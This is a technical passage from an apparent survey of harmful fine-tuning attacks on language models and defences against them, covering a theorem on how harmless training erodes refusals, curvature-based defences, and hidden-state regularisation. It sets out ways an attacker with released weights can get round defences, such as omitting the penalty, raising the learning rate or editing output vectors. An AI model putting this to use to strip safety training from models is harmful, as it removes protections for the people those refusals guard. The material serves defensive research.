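Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can weaken a model's refusals. Their explanation is that the training path can start at right angles to the directions in weight space that safety depends on, and then bend towards them. Random updates, by contrast, ought to be safe. If safety depends on only d directions in a space of n weights, a random update has, on average, a share d/n of its squared length in those directions. With d = 1,000 and n = 8 billion, the share is one part in 8 million.

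They find these directions with the Fisher information matrix F, which is the same average of ggᵀ as in BECON's Gauss-Newton matrix, but taken over prompts that test safety. The safety loss measures how far the model's answers to these prompts have moved from the original ones. For a small weight change Δ, it is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The eigenvectors of F with the d largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace, where a small weight change of a given size raises the safety loss most.

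Let g now be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the released weights, and H its Hessian. The theorem has three main conditions:

1. F has d large eigenvalues, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. g has almost no component in the sensitive subspace.
3. Hg does have a component there, whose length, after multiplication by F^{1/2}, is at least γ.

Under gradient flow, the weights start with velocity −g and acceleration Hg, so

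Δ(t) = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³).

The first term has almost no sensitive component, so movement into the sensitive subspace grows as t². The safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows by at least about γ²t⁴/8.

### A worked example

Suppose that the training loss is −x − xy, the safety loss is y²/2 and the model starts at the origin. The gradient g of the training loss is (−1 − y, −x), which equals (−1, 0) at the start and so has no component along y, the sensitive direction. The Hessian H of the training loss has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so at the start Hg = (0, 1), which points along y.

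Gradient flow gives dx/dt = 1 + y and dy/dt = x. When t is small, x ≈ t and y ≈ t²/2, so the safety loss is about t⁴/8, and doubling t multiplies it by about 16.

The exact solution is x = sinh t and y = cosh t − 1. Between t = 0.1 and t = 0.2, the safety loss rises from 0.0000125 to 0.000201, a factor of 16.1. Between t = 1 and t = 2, it rises by a factor of about 26, because the fourth-power law is accurate only for small t.

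At a learning rate of 0.1, the first update leads to (0.1, 0) and does not change safety. The second leads to (0.2, 0.01), where safety has changed, so a developer who checked only the first update would miss the problem.

### A gap in the proof

The fourth-power law does not follow from the three conditions alone. The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ has an error of order ‖Δ‖³, and ‖Δ‖ grows in proportion to t. The proof therefore subtracts an error of order t³ from a term of order t⁴, and the error can be larger than the term when t is small.

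A counterexample keeps the same training loss but uses the safety loss ½(y − x²/2)². F, g and H are unchanged at the origin, so all three conditions still hold. But the training path follows the curve y = x²/2 very closely, so the safety loss grows only as t⁸/128.

The law holds if the safety loss is exactly quadratic near the released weights, as y²/2 is, and the first gradient has no sensitive component. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but they prove only that the safety loss can grow this way.

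### Which fine-tuning the theorem covers

Condition 2 describes harmless fine-tuning, where the first gradient has no component in the sensitive subspace. When someone trains on harmful answers, the gradient will usually have such a component from the first step. Movement into the subspace then grows in proportion to t, and the safety loss in proportion to t². For example, with a training loss of −y and a safety loss of y²/2, the damage at t = 0.1 is 0.005, which is 400 times the damage in the worked example.

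The theorem therefore applies mainly to ordinary users who weaken a model by accident. It is also evidence against defences that keep updates orthogonal to a fixed set of safety directions, although these defences require control of the later training. Because the theorem gives a lower bound on damage, it cannot prove that a defence works.

The experiments test only parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. With one gradient per answer, the estimate can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some concentration was certain.

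They also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated ΔᵀFΔ from the final weight changes. When they trained all the weights, the more damaging datasets mostly gave higher values of ΔᵀFΔ. On Llama, 100 mathematics problems raised harmfulness from 1.11 to 1.38 on a five-point scale, while 100 examples of bad medical advice raised it to 3.65. The pattern was unclear with LoRA. None of these tests measured γ or tracked damage over time, so the fourth-power law remains untested on language models. Hg is a single Hessian-vector product, so measuring the initial bend should take little computation.

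### Whether to raise curvature or lower it

SpecDef raises the largest curvature of the harmful loss, while Antibody is designed to flatten that loss. Sharpness-aware unlearning flattens the forget loss. In GradDiff, the forget loss is the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, so their Hessians have the same singular values, and flattening one loss also flattens the other. BECON combines a plateau with a high condition number.

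A harmful loss that depends on only two weights shows when each approach works. In every row below, the attacker uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/σ_max and has to lower the loss by 0.5 to reach the minimum.

| Design | Harmful loss | Starting point | Gradient length | Learning rate | Steps to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High curvature, no plateau | ½(100x² + 0.01y²) | (0.1, 0) | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
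| Flat in every direction | ½(0.01x² + 0.01y²) | (0, 10) | 0.1 | 100 | 1 |
| Plateau with one steep direction | ½(100x² + 0.01y²) | (0, 10) | 0.1 | 0.01 | About 3,500 |

Raising curvature slows the attack if the attacker has to move along flat directions and cannot take smaller steps along steep directions than along flat ones. In the first row, the attacker moves only along the steep direction.

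The advice to flatten the loss assumes that the attacker does not raise the learning rate to compensate. Rosati and colleagues object to flat losses in general because the attacker can do this, though they think flattening tied to particular singular vectors might give some resistance. For sharpness-aware unlearning, the advice also assumes that the attacker stays near the released weights.

Antibody's assumptions suit a fine-tuning service, where the provider sets the learning rate and each batch mixes harmful and harmless examples. Nguyen and colleagues show that one update on harmless examples barely changes the loss on a harmful example if the gradients of the model's outputs on the two are dissimilar. That result covers one small step, and the worked example shows how damage can begin on the second. If an attacker trains only on harmful text, there are no harmless gradients to counteract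 the harmful ones.

BECON's advice corresponds to the third row. It relies on a convex loss, a learning rate low enough for the steep direction, and a starting point where the remaining error lies along the flat direction.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if some direction is nearly flat, the harmful gradient can be small even when the model is not close to learning the harmful task. In the third row, a gradient of length 0.1 leaves a gap of 0.5. If both directions had a curvature of 100, the same gradient would leave a gap of 0.00005.

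The two recommendations conflict because SpecDef requires a large σ_max and complete flatness requires a small one. A plateau with steep directions elsewhere avoids this conflict, but SpecDef does not produce one because its rescaling also enlarges gradients.

### The case for the final hidden state

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, argue that a language model has too many redundant weights to defend in weight space, because harmful training can find a way around any limited set of constraints. They support this with three tests on Llama-3.1-8B:

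- With a penalty on the distance from the original weights, harmful answers rose from 8% to 73% between steps 60 and 600, while the distance stayed at about 0.9.
- With a penalty on activation changes in every layer, harmful answers rose from 12% to 59% while the average change stayed almost constant.
- When they confined each attack to a different random family of updates, all eight attacks produced more than 65% harmful answers. The eight weight changes were almost at right angles to one another.

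They also argue mathematically that random families of directions are nearly orthogonal and almost always contain one that lowers the harmful loss. A small enough first step in that direction is guaranteed to lower the loss, but the evidence that whole attacks succeed is experimental. The argument is strongest against defences that block particular directions. It does not rule out a plateau, where the gradient is small and therefore has only a small component in any direction.

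Lu and colleagues propose protecting the final hidden state h, the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt. The model scores each next token by the dot product of h with that token's output vector. If h and the output vectors stay fixed, the next-token probabilities also stay fixed, however the earlier layers change.

Their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, stores h₀, the original hidden state, for a few harmful prompts called anchors. During fine-tuning it adds the penalty

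λ × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the anchors.

With eight anchors, an average of 5.7% of answers were harmful across four tasks, compared with 70.7% with no defence and 62.3% with Booster. With a single anchor, about 6% were harmful in the film-review test. Penalising an earlier layer left at least 55.9% of answers harmful, probably because later layers could compensate.

The defender must control later training to use this method, because the penalty is part of the fine-tuning loss. Lu and colleagues assume a service whose provider includes the penalty. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, and without it 67.8% of answers in Lu and colleagues' film-review test were harmful. The comparison with Booster is uneven because Booster acts only before the user's training begins, while this method also needs control during it.

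An attacker with the weights could also change the output vectors. Suppose h = (1, 0) and the output vectors are (2, 0) for a refusal token and (1, 0) for a harmful one, so their scores are 2 and 1. Changing the second vector to (3, 0) raises the harmful token's score to 3 without changing h. Even if h and the output vectors stay fixed, the guarantee covers only the first token of the answer to that exact prompt. The evidence of protection for other prompts and later tokens is experimental.

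### What each theorem describes

Some theorems about speed favour the defender because they limit how fast an attack can go, while others favour the attacker because they limit how slow it can be. No result below bounds how harmful a released language model can eventually become.

| Kind of result | Defence or paper | Object | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's estimate or update | SEAM | Gradient of the cosine term | Hessians change at a bounded rate | Error shrinks roughly in proportion to the shift |
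| Defender's estimate or update | PATCHER | Gradient through a simulated attack | Plain gradient descent, bounded curvature, low learning rate | Relative error has an upper bound |
| Defender's estimate or update | BECON | Gauss-Newton matrix | Labels sampled from the model | Estimate is correct on average |
| Defender's estimate or update | Condition-number immunization | One step on a single penalty | Small step, unique extreme singular value | Condition number moves the intended way |
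| Defender's estimate or update | SpecDef | Largest curvature at release | Suitable Hessian block, aligned matrices | Larger weight matrices raise a lower bound on curvature |
| Speed or cost of an attack | Classical condition-number bound | Distance from the optimum | Strong convexity, learning rate 1/σ_max | Limits how slow the attack can be |
| Speed or cost of an attack | BECON | Remaining harmful loss | Strong convexity, full-batch gradient descent | Limits progress if gradients stay small |
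| Speed or cost of an attack | SpecDef, step counts | Number of training steps | Smooth loss, also convex for the accelerated method | Gives a number of steps that is always enough |
| Speed or cost of an attack | SpecDef, limit theorem | Cost of undoing the rescaling | Feed-forward network | A model about k times larger reduces M to M^{1/k} |
| Speed or cost of an attack | Antibody | Harmful loss after one harmless update | Small step, dissimilar gradients | Loss barely changes |
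| Speed or cost of an attack | RepSelect | Overlap between attack and defence updates | Attack update is a multiple of the defender's gradient | Gives the overlapping share, not the distance moved |
| Speed or cost of an attack | Springer and colleagues | Safety loss early in harmless training | Three conditions, exactly quadratic safety loss, no initial sensitive component | Loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ |
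| Final outcome | RepNoise | Probability of reaching harmful weights | Simplified model of training | Claims that less information lowers the probability, but the proof has a gap |
| Final outcome | SDD | General accuracy after harmful training | Simplified feature-selection model | Accuracy can fall for suitable parameter settings |
| Final outcome | Lu and colleagues | Next token after an anchored prompt | Hidden state and output vectors stay fixed | Token probabilities stay fixed |
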